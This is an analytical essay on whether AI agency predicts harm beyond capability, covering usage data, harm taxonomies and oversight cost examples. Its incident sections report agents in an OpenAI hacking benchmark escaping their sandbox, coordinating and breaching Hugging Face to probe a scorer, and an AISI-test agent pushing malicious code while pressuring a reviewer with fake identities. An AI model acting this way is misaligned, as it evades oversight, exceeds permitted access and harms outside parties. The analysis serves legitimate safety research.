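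A smooth line is not conclusive, because Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, which blurs sudden changes, and users who switch to a new model gradually would blur them further. Run length is also an imperfect measure of autonomy, since a more capable model may finish the same job sooner, while users may attempt longer runs with it. But the longest runs became somewhat shorter after mid-January, and nobody has suggested that Claude had become less capable. Anthropic's explanations are that the number of users doubled by mid-February and that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

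Differences between users support the same conclusion. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. They seem to have moved from approving every action to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. These differences would not appear in a capability score for the model, because new and experienced users can use the same model.

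So how much autonomy an agent exercises depends on more than its capability, though a critic who counts human oversight as part of the deployment setting can accept this.

How often Claude stops to ask for clarification also affects its autonomy. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic trains Claude to stop and ask. Another model with the same skills and permissions might continue without asking, which would make it more autonomous in use. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments, so the number of questions doesn't show that asking prevents mistakes.

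### Harder tasks get less supervision

In the API sample, a human was involved in 87% of the tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. The share of calls without a human was about two and a half times as high on the complex tasks. Anthropic suggests two reasons: approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, and complex work may come disproportionately from experienced users, who supervise less closely.

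This makes it difficult to learn the effect of agency from records of real use. If unsupervised agents made more serious mistakes, the cause might be the lack of supervision or the difficulty of their tasks. An analyst can't tell which without comparing tasks of similar difficulty.

The error can also run in the other direction, since people tend to supervise work more closely when a mistake would be expensive. Suppose the shop lets its refund model pay small claims by itself but sends large ones to the clerk. There are 1,000 small claims averaging $10 and 1,000 large ones averaging $200, and the model wrongly approves 40 in each group.

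- The small claims, with no clerk, cost the shop 40 × $10 = $400.
- For the large claims, the clerk catches 30 of the 40 mistakes, so the shop loses 10 × $200 = $2,000.

The arrangement with more agency looks five times safer in these records because the manager assigned the clerk to the large claims, where more money was at stake. If the shop took the clerk off those claims, its loss on them would rise from $2,000 to $8,000.

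Correcting for this requires knowing each task's difficulty, its stakes and what happened afterwards. Anthropic's API data include estimates of difficulty and stakes but not outcomes. Anthropic also can't reliably link separate API calls into sessions, so it can't trace a loss back through the steps that led to it.

### The Hugging Face breach

Incident reports have the opposite gap. They describe damage in detail, but they rarely give the number of similar runs in which nothing happened.

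In July 2026, OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) uses more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 agent transcripts to reconstruct what happened next. Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and employs Mitchell and her co-authors. The agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and copied some private data.

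Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that had no valid solution. They had worked out how to produce the answers the benchmark asked for, but they believed an automated scorer would check their method and reject any answer obtained by cheating. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check the method, so breaking into Hugging Face's systems could not have raised their scores.

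Capability was necessary, because the agents found and combined previously unknown flaws in several pieces of software, which a weaker model could not have done. METR believes the group also achieved things that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably could not. If so, testing only one agent at a time would have underestimated what they could do together.

Access is harder to assess. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company had not applied the safeguards it uses in its products. It had switched off the filters against misuse for hacking and was not running the monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI believes those monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The agents had access to a service for installing software, and they exploited its flaws to reach the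 internet.

The official permissions gave the agents neither internet access nor contact with one another, but the agents acquired both, so a forecaster relying on the permissions would have been misled. The reductive view counts affordances as part of the deployment setting, but what these agents could access by the end depended on their skill and their willingness to use it. A critic can say that the real setting included an exploitable service all along, but nobody could have listed that service's unknown flaws in advance.

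### What the agents were inclined to do

METR found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain it. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Other agents saw what was happening and refused to help. Agents with similar knowledge and tools therefore acted differently.

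OpenAI attributes much of the behaviour to persistence. Before the incident, none of its models had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. Those 198 were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. The agents that drove the incident had also done an extraordinary amount of reasoning. This fits the idea that pursuing a goal over many steps is dangerous in itself, but an agent with an unsolvable task both runs for longer and has more reason to cheat. Longer runs also give it more time to come across a message board.

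Training seems to have contributed as well. In one of the training runs behind the main model in the attack, OpenAI found rising rates of certain kinds of cheating, such as searching for hidden files and probing network settings, which the training process rewarded. OpenAI also found more unauthorised messages between agents as the run went on. The model's capability was presumably rising too, but a capability score would not have shown that it was learning to look for ways around its restrictions.

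The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public with its usual safeguards, and an internal research model. According to OpenAI's technical report, the two were comparable in scale, but OpenAI had trained the internal model for persistence and for working with other agents, among other things. METR estimates that the internal model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%.

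These figures aren't a test of propensity with capability held constant. Models of similar scale can differ in capability, and the percentages show each model's share of the attackers, not the proportion of its agents that attacked. If OpenAI had launched 19 internal agents for every GPT-5.6 Sol agent, these shares would mean that the two models joined the attack at the same rate. The internal model had also been through training while agents had an earlier message board and unintended internet access, so it may have had practice that GPT-5.6 Sol lacked.

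A later experiment offers better evidence about the deployment setting. OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, then added the system prompt and surrounding software that it uses in ChatGPT. With these additions, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100. This is the most striking result in favour of explaining harm by deployment setting, but "could fall" describes a favourable case, and OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together. If the prompt caused most of the drop, the result gives less support to a critic who counts tools and oversight as part of the setting but not instructions.

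Both accounts of the breach call for some caution. OpenAI was explaining its own failure, and an unreleased model running without the usual safeguards is a less embarrassing cause than a fault in a product on sale. METR was more independent and took no payment, but it spent only six days on site. It also had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, do much of the reading because the transcripts were too long for people. METR caught errors in the model's work and thinks there were probably others.

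The Decoder reported that, besides this breach, METR had documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies. These incidents show that capable agents from several developers sometimes exceed their instructions. But the collection includes only runs that went wrong, so we can't use it to determine whether more agentic systems go wrong more often.

### Seven models on the same challenge

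The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem in the same month. It was also testing hacking skill, and its agents had to break into a simulated network. This time the agents had open internet access from the start, and AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) does give the total number of runs, which was 122 across seven models. In ten of them, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test.

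In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the person reviewing the changes, who refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the incidents did real harm, but it acknowledges that several came close and that avoiding harm depended on human vigilance.

In these runs, AISI tested different models in roughly the same setting, whereas the tool experiments tested the same model with different degrees of agency.

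| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models combined | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The runs were not independent, which weakens the evidence that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differ in inclination. With independent runs, two equally inclined models would show a gap this large by chance only about 2% of the time. But one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 out-of-scope actions to a single sustained line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent. The nine runs may therefore reflect one unusual decision and its consequences.

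The zero for the other models is also limited evidence that they stay in scope, because they averaged only about nine runs each. A model that went out of scope in 21% of its runs would still stay in scope for all nine about 12% of the time.

The setting also varied somewhat. AISI used two versions of the simulated network, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the intended task. A fair comparison would need those runs to be spread evenly across the models. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, though, because some agents went beyond the task even when they had the information to solve the challenge properly.

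The task was also underspecified, in Chan and colleagues' terms. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but it had not told them to use it only for that, or to leave real people alone. It had not previously been clear that models with safety training needed such instructions. The agents filled the gap with methods that AISI would have forbidden. An inventory of the models' skills and permissions would not have shown this omission, but someone checking for underspecification would have had a reason to ask what the instructions ruled out.

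The differences between models are harder to interpret. Mythos 5 may have gone out of scope more often because it was more prone to try, or because it was better at finding ways to do it. A weaker model may have been just as prone to try but found no way, while a stronger one might have solved the challenge before it had a reason to go out of scope. To separate these explanations, AISI would need to repeat the test with correct prompts and a simulated internet reset after each run, and separately measure how well each model can carry out the forbidden actions when told to.

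## Which harms do misuse, accident and capability categories miss?

The actions of the AISI agents that went out of scope are hard to classify as misuse or accident. No malicious user directed the agents, and they hadn't broken down, since they were still pursuing the goal AISI had set. Chan and colleagues regard agency as distinct from mistakes and bugs, and they expect it to bring harms of its own. If they are right, an analyst who uses only the older categories will miss some of those harms.

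### Harms expected from rising agency

Chan and colleagues begin with harms that are both systemic (they pervade a society) and delayed (they appear long after their cause). Even low-stakes decisions can produce such harms, because decisions that look trivial individually can together do damage that is hard to repair. They cite, as an example, evidence from 2022 that a single rent-setting algorithm might have contributed significantly to rising rents across the United States.

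An invented example shows how one algorithm could do this without any fault. A landlord charges $1,000 a month and fills 95% of her flats, so she earns an average of $950 per flat. If she alone raises the rent to $1,100, some tenants move to cheaper buildings, occupancy falls to 80% and she earns $880 per flat. If every landlord in town charges $1,100, tenants have nowhere cheaper to go, so occupancy falls only to 90% and each landlord earns $990 per flat. An algorithm that sets rents for all of them to maximise their revenue will choose the higher rent. It does what each landlord asked, and every remaining tenant pays $100 more a month.

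Chan and colleagues are also concerned about recommender systems trained with reinforcement learning to maximise long-run measures such as engagement, which platforms including YouTube and Facebook already use. These systems can have an incentive to change what users want or believe. Suppose a user would watch 30 minutes a day of videos that suit her present tastes. The system could instead spend 30 days steering her towards angrier videos. She would watch only 25 minutes a day during those 30 days, but 40 minutes a day afterwards. Steering her would reduce her total viewing over the first 30 days from 900 minutes to 750, but increase it over a year from 10,950 minutes to 14,150.

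An incentive to manipulate users doesn't prove that a system has done so. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is mixed on many of social media's suspected effects, including mental illness and political polarisation. They also accept that many of these harms don't involve algorithms trained to act over long periods.

Another class of harm is the loss of collective self-governance, a community's ability to decide together how to run itself. Power could move away from humans altogether. A society might hand its tax policy to a system in one decision, or separate groups might each delegate a little more to save money, with no group facing enough risk to worry about it. Taking control back could be difficult. Designers struggle to specify the right objective, and even a system trained on the right one may behave differently in a new environment. People may also be unable to work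 out a system's plan from a single decision. Chan and colleagues draw on Lazar's argument that political authority loses its legitimacy when the people subject to it can't understand the reasons for its decisions.

Power could also concentrate in a "coding elite", Burrell and Fourcade's term for the developers, executives, investors and professors who control widely used algorithms. Industry already produces most large-scale results in machine learning. Chan and colleagues expect increasingly agentic systems to extend this group's influence to tasks that algorithms can't yet do, such as running a business or setting national economic policy.

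Their remaining class is harms that nobody has identified yet. They think these harms could come from reward hacking, as when a system playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners scored highly by driving in circles instead of finishing the race. The harms could also come from instrumental goals, which are useful for reaching many other goals. Systems with very different objectives might all try to acquire money, for example. No classification can place a harm that nobody has identified, so this class can't show that classifying by agency covers more than the rival classifications do. Reward hacking and instrumental goals can show this if the rival classifications leave them out.

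### The rival classifications

Zwetsloot and Dafoe define misuse as people using AI unethically, and accidents as harm from systems that behave in unintended ways. They object that both categories tend to focus attention on the last step before the harm. They give the example of Europe's railways before the First World War. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them, but interlocking timetables required countries to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and some historians think this helped to start the war and widen it.

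They therefore add a structural perspective, which considers how a technology changes the incentives and surroundings in which people make decisions. This perspective is most useful when changing one person's behaviour would barely change the risk. Their examples are unstable nuclear deterrence, monopolistic markets and the displacement of workers.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a similar threefold division, but defines systemic risks more narrowly, as those that result from widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI. It treats agency as something that makes malfunctions worse. Agents act autonomously, so people have less chance to intervene before a failure causes harm.

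The AI Risk Repository, a database led by researchers at MIT, combines many such schemes. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. The repository's causal taxonomy, as currently worded in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, sorts each risk by whether a human or an AI caused it, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment, with an "other" option for each question. A risk is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, whether the goal is a person's or an AI's. Risks classed as both "AI" and "intentional" can therefore include a system that does harm by pursuing its objective effectively, which is the case Chan and colleagues wanted to distinguish from bugs.

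Intent is often hard to establish. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) coded the 1,612 risks in the April 2025 version of *The AI Risk Repository*. They classed 34% as intentional, 35% as unintentional, and 31% as "other" because the source hadn't made the intent clear. They also classed 20% as having an ambiguous cause or one that was neither human nor AI. Since they recorded each risk as its source presented it, some of this ambiguity reflects vague writing in the sources.

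Researchers at Google DeepMind chose their categories by remedy. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, grouped together harms that call for similar safeguards:

- **Misuse:** a user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm through a short sequence of outputs, without knowing that it will.
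- **Structural risks:** several people, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully, in a way that changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have prevented.

They use "knowingly" broadly enough to include an "instinctive" bias the model learned in training. They also say that the four areas overlap and do not cover everything. The Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI use a similar list, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) gives as misuse, loss of control, accident and systemic risks.

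### Sorting six cases

In the table below, a case has a good place if it meets a category's definition and an analyst using that category would think to look for it. Its place is forced if putting it there requires stretching the definition or guessing at a missing fact. The last column uses the nine dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues listed. The MIT column leaves out timing, which doesn't help separate these cases.

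| Case | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | MIT causal taxonomy | Shah and colleagues | Dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a user weapons advice | Good: misuse | Good: malicious use | Good: human, intentional | Good: misuse | Good: weapons acquisition |
| An agent deletes a database by mistake | Good: accident | Good: malfunction | Good: AI, unintentional | Good: mistake | No place |
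| A pricing algorithm raises rents | Good: structural | No place | Forced: cause and intent unclear | Forced: structural | No place |
| An agent breaks into another company to do well on a test | Forced: accident | Forced: malfunction | Good: AI, intentional | Good: misalignment | Good: cyber-offence |
| People gradually hand decisions to machines | Good: structural | Good: systemic | Forced: human, unintentional | Good: structural | No place |
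| Someone makes fake intimate images | Good: misuse | Good: malicious use | Good: human, intentional | Good: misuse | No place |

Sorting by capability misses the most harms, four out of six, partly because Shevlane and colleagues were looking for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe. Deleting a database takes no special skill, and fake intimate images cause harm, but not on that scale.

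The pricing algorithm is the hardest case to place. It isn't general-purpose AI, so it falls outside the scope of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It fits the structural perspective of Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who ask whether a technology creates new conflicts between private gain and public harm. Shah and colleagues' structural category is stricter. If a single algorithm sets the rents, changing it might prevent the harm, in which case the example doesn't meet the second half of their definition. In the MIT taxonomy, the cause could be the algorithm or the landlords who adopted it, and whether the rent increase was an "expected outcome" depends on what the landlords foresaw. If they used the software knowing it would let them avoid competing, many people would call it misuse.

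The break-in fits the literal definition of an accident, since the developer did not intend it. But someone trying to prevent accidents would mainly look for errors, such as a self-driving car misunderstanding the road. According to METR, the Hugging Face attackers had not misunderstood their task. The break-in also does not meet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* definition of loss of control, which requires that there be no clear path to regaining control.

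When people gradually hand over decisions to AI, each person delegates on purpose but nobody chooses the overall result. Under the MIT causal taxonomy, a coder has to classify this as either intentional, based on the individual steps, or unintentional, based on the overall result. The MIT repository's separate list of risk domains handles it better because it has an entry for the loss of human agency and autonomy.

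ASIS, an association for security professionals, describes the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as listing fake intimate images under misuse. But the good rating under Shah and colleagues' scheme holds only if the user defied the developer. If a company built an app to undress people in photographs, its users would be doing what it intended, and the scheme's definition of misuse would not apply.

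### Harm with no culprit and no fault

The higher rents and the handed-over decisions support the strongest claim for adding a category, which is that some harms involve neither a malicious user nor a malfunction. The rent algorithm achieved the objective its owners gave it, and an engineer would find no faults in it, though a critic could call the higher rents a malfunction because they hurt tenants.

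The division into misuse and accidents does miss some harms, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe had already pointed this out in 2019 without using agency to explain it. They wrote that AI could harm society even if there were no accidents and nobody obviously misused it. Agency is the missing category only if the harms left out depend on how agentic the system is.

In the rent example, the harm depends only a little on agency. Requiring each landlord to approve the new rent would change nothing, because each would approve a price that earns her $990 instead of $950. A shorter planning horizon wouldn't help either, since the higher price earns more in the first month. Underspecification does matter, because the landlords asked for more revenue without saying how to get it. A rule against using other buildings' rents might have kept rents near $1,000. But the main cause is that one algorithm sets prices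 for competing landlords, and none of the four characteristics describes that.

The recommender is a better example for Chan and colleagues. Its users mean no harm and the software works. Lengthening the period over which it maximises viewing is enough to make steering the user worthwhile, even if the model's predictive ability and its place in the product stay the same. An analyst who looked for long-term planning would have reason to ask about that period, while one who looked for malicious users or faulty predictions would not.

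Agency also helps explain the break-in, but so does hacking skill, which gave a capability analyst good reason to look for a break-in too.

People can give up much of their control over decisions to a tool that only advises them, so this harm is less closely tied to agency than it may seem. A minister who always accepts a program's tax recommendations, for example, has in effect let it set the taxes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes early evidence of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's outputs without enough scrutiny.

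### Do "structural" and "misalignment" already cover these harms?

Critics of an agency-based account can abandon the twofold division and defend the newer schemes instead. Their "misalignment" category covers the break-in well, so agency adds no coverage here. Shah and colleagues tell developers to expect systems that knowingly act against the developers' intent, and a developer who took this seriously would test for it.

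However, misalignment is close to an idea about agency. In their overview, Shah and colleagues name the main driver of misalignment as an AI that is an adversary. A faulty spreadsheet can't be an adversary, because it doesn't choose actions based on their expected effects. A critic who uses misalignment to show that agency is redundant is therefore still relying partly on agency. The overlap is only partial because the broad sense of "knowingly" would also count as misaligned a model that habitually gives biased answers, with no plan and no tools.

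The gradual loss of control over decisions fits most obviously under "structural" risk. But *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that the category's boundaries will be vague if people define structural risks as those with especially important structural causes. It also notes that structural risks overlap with misuse and accidents.

An accident can also have structural causes, as in a fatal 2018 crash that Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe. One of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief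 executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

Calling a harm structural can also obscure who could have prevented it. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah, first author of the DeepMind paper, notes that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Another commenter takes the post to be about harm from negligence, which nobody intends but someone should have prevented, and places it between accident and misuse. The rent case might belong there if the people who sold or used the software could have foreseen what it would do.

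The DeepMind scheme can miss the harm done by the recommender. The user hasn't asked for anything harmful, so this isn't misuse. It isn't a mistake either, because a mistake involves a short sequence of outputs and steering her takes a month. One company could stop the harm by changing one system, so it isn't structural. It counts as misalignment only if the company objects to the steering, and a company that cares mainly about viewing time may not object. Shah and colleagues never claimed to cover everything, but someone using an agency-based account would know to check for long-term planning.

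A critic could reasonably reply that the scheme misses the recommender for the same reason it misses the undressing app. It defines misuse and misalignment by the developer's intent, and barely covers developers who want or tolerate the harm. Adding a category for developers' harmful aims would cover both cases without referring to agency. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition of misuse, which covers anyone who uses AI unethically, arguably includes such developers already. But a company can also set a long-run target without realising that the target rewards manipulation. In that case nobody has a harmful aim, but someone still needs a reason to examine the target.

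The MIT repository provides a rough check on whether analysts had already thought of these harms. In the version with 65 frameworks, Slattery and colleagues found that 48% covered AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, a category that explicitly includes reward hacking and power-seeking. Concentration of power appeared in 41%, and loss of human agency and autonomy in 33%. So most of the harms that Chan and colleagues describe were already in many frameworks, but the average framework covered only 8 of the repository's 24 kinds of risk, and an analyst who relied on a single one could easily miss them.

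Multi-agent risks were much rarer, appearing in about three of the 65 frameworks (5%). This gap looks serious after the Hugging Face breach.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification for people who audit AI systems, has a separate category for agentic AI, which covers both tool use by single agents and failures among groups of them. The paper reports that only a few frameworks, all from 2025 and 2026, correspond closely to this category, and that others match it only weakly. This shows that few frameworks used the label, but older ones may cover the same harms under other names. One of the paper's examples is an agent that has permission to delete files and interprets an instruction too broadly. This is nearly the same as the deleted database case, which four of the five classifications in the table place without difficulty. The paper's other main example, a network of agents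 whose conflicting objectives produce behaviour that none of them intended, is better evidence of a gap.

### What sorting by agency misses

An agency-based account does not fit two of the six cases well. A chatbot can give weapons advice without any tools or plans, and software that makes fake intimate images does nothing beyond producing the image requested. These systems could do enormous damage while scoring low on all four characteristics of agency, and a regulator who examined the most agentic systems first would reach them last.

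The same is true of systems that only classify or predict. Suppose the shop has a clerk approve every refund again and uses its model only to score how believable each complaint is. If the model gives lower scores to customers who write in a second language, and the clerk follows the scores, those customers will lose money they are owed. The model has very little agency, since its only goal is an accurate score and it doesn't operate the payment system. Discrimination and toxic content made up 15% of the risks in the April 2025 repository, and 70% of the frameworks covered them.

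Passive systems can also contribute to the largest harms. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how AI might improve data collection and analysis enough for one country to track another's hidden missiles. The second country might then fear losing its ability to retaliate and feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. The AI would only have analysed data, and the fighting might not involve autonomous weapons. A classification by agency would rank this system near the bottom, even though it raised the risk of nuclear war.

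Chan and colleagues don't claim that agency accounts for every harm. They present their work as continuing research on automated decision-making, including its use in courts and hospitals. So these omissions count against sorting harms by agency alone, but not against using it alongside the other categories.

Harms from interaction between simple systems are a more awkward omission, because they can look just like the systemic harms that Chan and colleagues attribute to agency. *The Risk Isn't Agency. It's Interaction*, a blog post by a researcher who builds simulations of many interacting agents, argues that trouble starts long before systems have goals of their own. In one of the researcher's models, a simulated commuter follows a fixed rule, boarding when a train has arrived and isn't full. The post argues, without offering measurements, that once systems respond to one another's outputs,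 small errors can spread even if each component is predictable and has passed its own tests. One commenter, who runs separate AI agents for building software, posting on social media and answering email, reports having to add a layer of coordination because the agents kept interfering with one another, but that is one person's experience.

Suppose two landlords each set rent with a one-line script instead of a learning algorithm. Every month, the first script sets rent 5% above the second landlord's because the first building is nicer. The second script then sets rent 1% below the first landlord's so that the second building looks like a bargain. Each round multiplies the second landlord's rent by 1.05 × 0.99 = 1.0395, so a rent of $1,000 reaches about $1,592 after twelve months unless tenants leave or someone notices.

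Neither script plans ahead or tries to maximise anything, and the landlords have specified every step. The scripts set rents without human approval, so they score highly on directness of impact, but so would a script that kept the rent at $1,000. Capability tests wouldn't reveal the problem either, because each script can only multiply. The problem arises because each script takes the other's output as its input, and someone who examined either one alone would find a sensible pricing rule.

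## Does the degree of agency change the choice of safeguards?

A classification can miss some harms and still help people choose safeguards. In decision theory, information is useful for a decision only if at least one possible finding would change the best action. If the shop would keep the clerk whatever it learned about the refund model's agency, then learning about that agency would be useless for that decision, even if it helped the shop forecast its losses more accurately.

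### The price of a clerk

Suppose the refund model pays 10,000 refunds and 1% of them are wrong. Each wrong refund costs the shop $200, so the shop loses $20,000 if nobody checks. A clerk can check refunds for $0.50 each and catches 90% of the mistakes. Checking every refund costs $5,000, and the ten mistakes the clerk misses cost another $2,000. The total is $7,000, so the shop should pay for the clerk.

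A second shop uses the same model but can recover four fifths of any money it pays out wrongly, so each mistake costs it only $40. Without a clerk it loses $4,000. With one, it spends $5,000 on checking and loses $400 to missed mistakes, or $5,400 in all. This shop should let the model pay by itself. In general, checking is worthwhile when

error rate × share of errors caught × cost of an error > cost of a check

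With these numbers, a mistake has to cost more than about $56.

The model's capability is the same in both shops, so the managers could not have used a capability score to decide what to do. The right choice depended on the stakes, particularly whether the shop could undo a mistake. Directness of impact also matters, because without the clerk the model's mistakes take effect directly. But the managers decide how direct the impact will be and how much their instructions leave open, so these parts of agency are more a result of their decision than information they use to make it.

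Goal-directedness is different, because a manager has to find out how goal-directed a model is. Suppose two models are equally able to check a customer's order history. One usually checks it and gets 1% of refunds wrong, while the other usually doesn't and gets 3% wrong.

| Cost of a mistake | Error rate | Total without a clerk | Total with a clerk | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 1% | $4,000 | $5,400 | No clerk |
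| $40 | 3% | $12,000 | $6,200 | Clerk |
| $200 | 1% | $20,000 | $7,000 | Clerk |
| $200 | 3% | $60,000 | $11,000 | Clerk |

If a mistake costs $40, the manager needs a clerk only for the careless model. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to have either model. On average, hiring the clerk regardless would cost her $5,800, while testing the model and hiring the clerk only if it is careless would cost $5,100, so a perfect test is worth up to $700 to her. If a mistake costs $200, she needs the clerk for either model, so the test wouldn't help her decide whether to hire one, although she would learn whether to expect a total cost of $7,000 or $11,000.

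For common mistakes that a clerk can easily recognise, the manager can skip the test of goal-directedness and just measure the error rate in a sample of refunds. But a sample of 1,000 refunds will probably contain no example of a mistake that happens once in 100,000, however expensive it is. It also won't show what the model does in situations the shop has not yet put it in. In both cases, she has to reason from the model's general tendencies.

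### What an agent can do and what it may do

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, treat an agent's autonomy as something for an organisation to decide. They work for the oil company ExxonMobil, which already had a process for reviewing AI projects but no structured way to decide how much an agent should do by itself. They compare agents to employees, who may be able to do a task but still need approval first.

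In their procedure, reviewers rate what the system can do on a scale from C1 to C5, then choose what it is allowed to do on a scale from A1 to A5.

| Level | What the system can do (C) | What the system may do (A) | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns and return results when called | Carry out one limited task each time a person calls it | "Hands on" |
| 2 | Reason well enough to help with decisions | Recommend actions that people carry out | "Instructions on" |
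| 3 | Plan and use tools to finish a task that a person defines | Act in several steps under supervision | "Eyes on" |
| 4 | Plan and finish open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, with no approval of single steps | "Mind on" |
| 5 | Run whole operations, monitor them and adapt | Make and carry out decisions within a policy that people have set | "Mind off" |

The C rating limits the A level, so a C3 system can go no higher than A3. Reviewers then decide whether the risk is acceptable by considering the possible damage, whether people can reverse the system's actions, and who would answer for a failure. If the risk is too high, they choose a lower A level. If it is unacceptable even at A1, the company should redesign the system before using it.

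A refund model that drafts proposals for the clerk to carry out would be at A2. At A3, it could make payments that the clerk approves or that the shop can reverse. At A4, it would make payments without the clerk's approval, even when the shop cannot reverse them. The two shops in the example could therefore give the same model different levels.

Zheng and colleagues describe two ExxonMobil systems. The first finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It rates C4 because it can turn the request "find and fix data gaps" into a series of jobs for smaller agents, each rated only C3. ExxonMobil runs it at A3, with a supervisor who approves consequential actions, because a badly managed repair could corrupt data that other systems use. The second helps engineers with about 20,000 field reports a year. It rates C3 but runs at A2, so it only gives advice. Nobody can check its conclusions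 against an independent record, and engineers can't undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

In these cases, a company restricts agents below their technical limit for reasons that a capability rating leaves out. They are weak evidence that the second scale changes decisions, though. Both systems run exactly one level below their ceiling, so subtracting one from the C rating would have given the same results. Zheng and colleagues say that a one-level gap is not always necessary, and that the data system could also run at A2 and move up as the company gains confidence. But they have not yet evaluated the procedure across many applications, and they don't report whether it has prevented any harm.

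The C scale also depends partly on agency. A system moves from C3 to C4 by working from a goal instead of a defined task, which is close to what Chan and colleagues call underspecification. The procedure separates ability from permission, and both of its scales contain parts of agency.

### What developers' frameworks respond to

The largest AI developers mostly tie their strongest safeguards to capability thresholds, but they often include autonomy in their definition of the capability. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI judged that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". Working without that guidance is a component of agency, but the rating depends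 on whether Astra can do it, so Astra would keep the rating even if OpenAI required an employee to approve every command.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes further by making one threshold depend on how a model is used as well as what it can do. The threshold, which covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, appears in a table of "capability or usage" thresholds in the version in force since July 2026. It applies when people rely heavily on a system that has extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate ability to work toward goals and deceive on its own. Anthropic expects AI systems working inside AI companies to meet this description first, since they might interfere with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety.

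The recommended safeguards differ accordingly. For models that could help amateurs make biological weapons, Anthropic recommends restrictions that users can't easily get around and precautions against theft of the model. For the misaligned system, it recommends dividing up internal access, reviewing code, monitoring the model's behaviour, and gathering evidence that the model either can't sabotage work unnoticed or isn't inclined to try. A filter against questions about pathogens would not stop an agent from secretly altering its successor's training data.

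Among these frameworks, this is the clearest case in which something like agency changes which safeguards apply, although the threshold doesn't refer to agency as a whole. The policy requires all of its factors together, as Bengio and colleagues do with their three conditions for losing control. So even though a critic can classify reliance and access as part of the deployment setting and the rest as capabilities, a developer can't apply the policy by assessing each factor separately.

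Anthropic presents these safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. For this threshold, Anthropic itself plans to publish regular Risk Reports on its models' capabilities and propensities and on how it monitors them. The reports must cover any internal model that the company deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research, though using the same model as an assistant would not automatically trigger this requirement.

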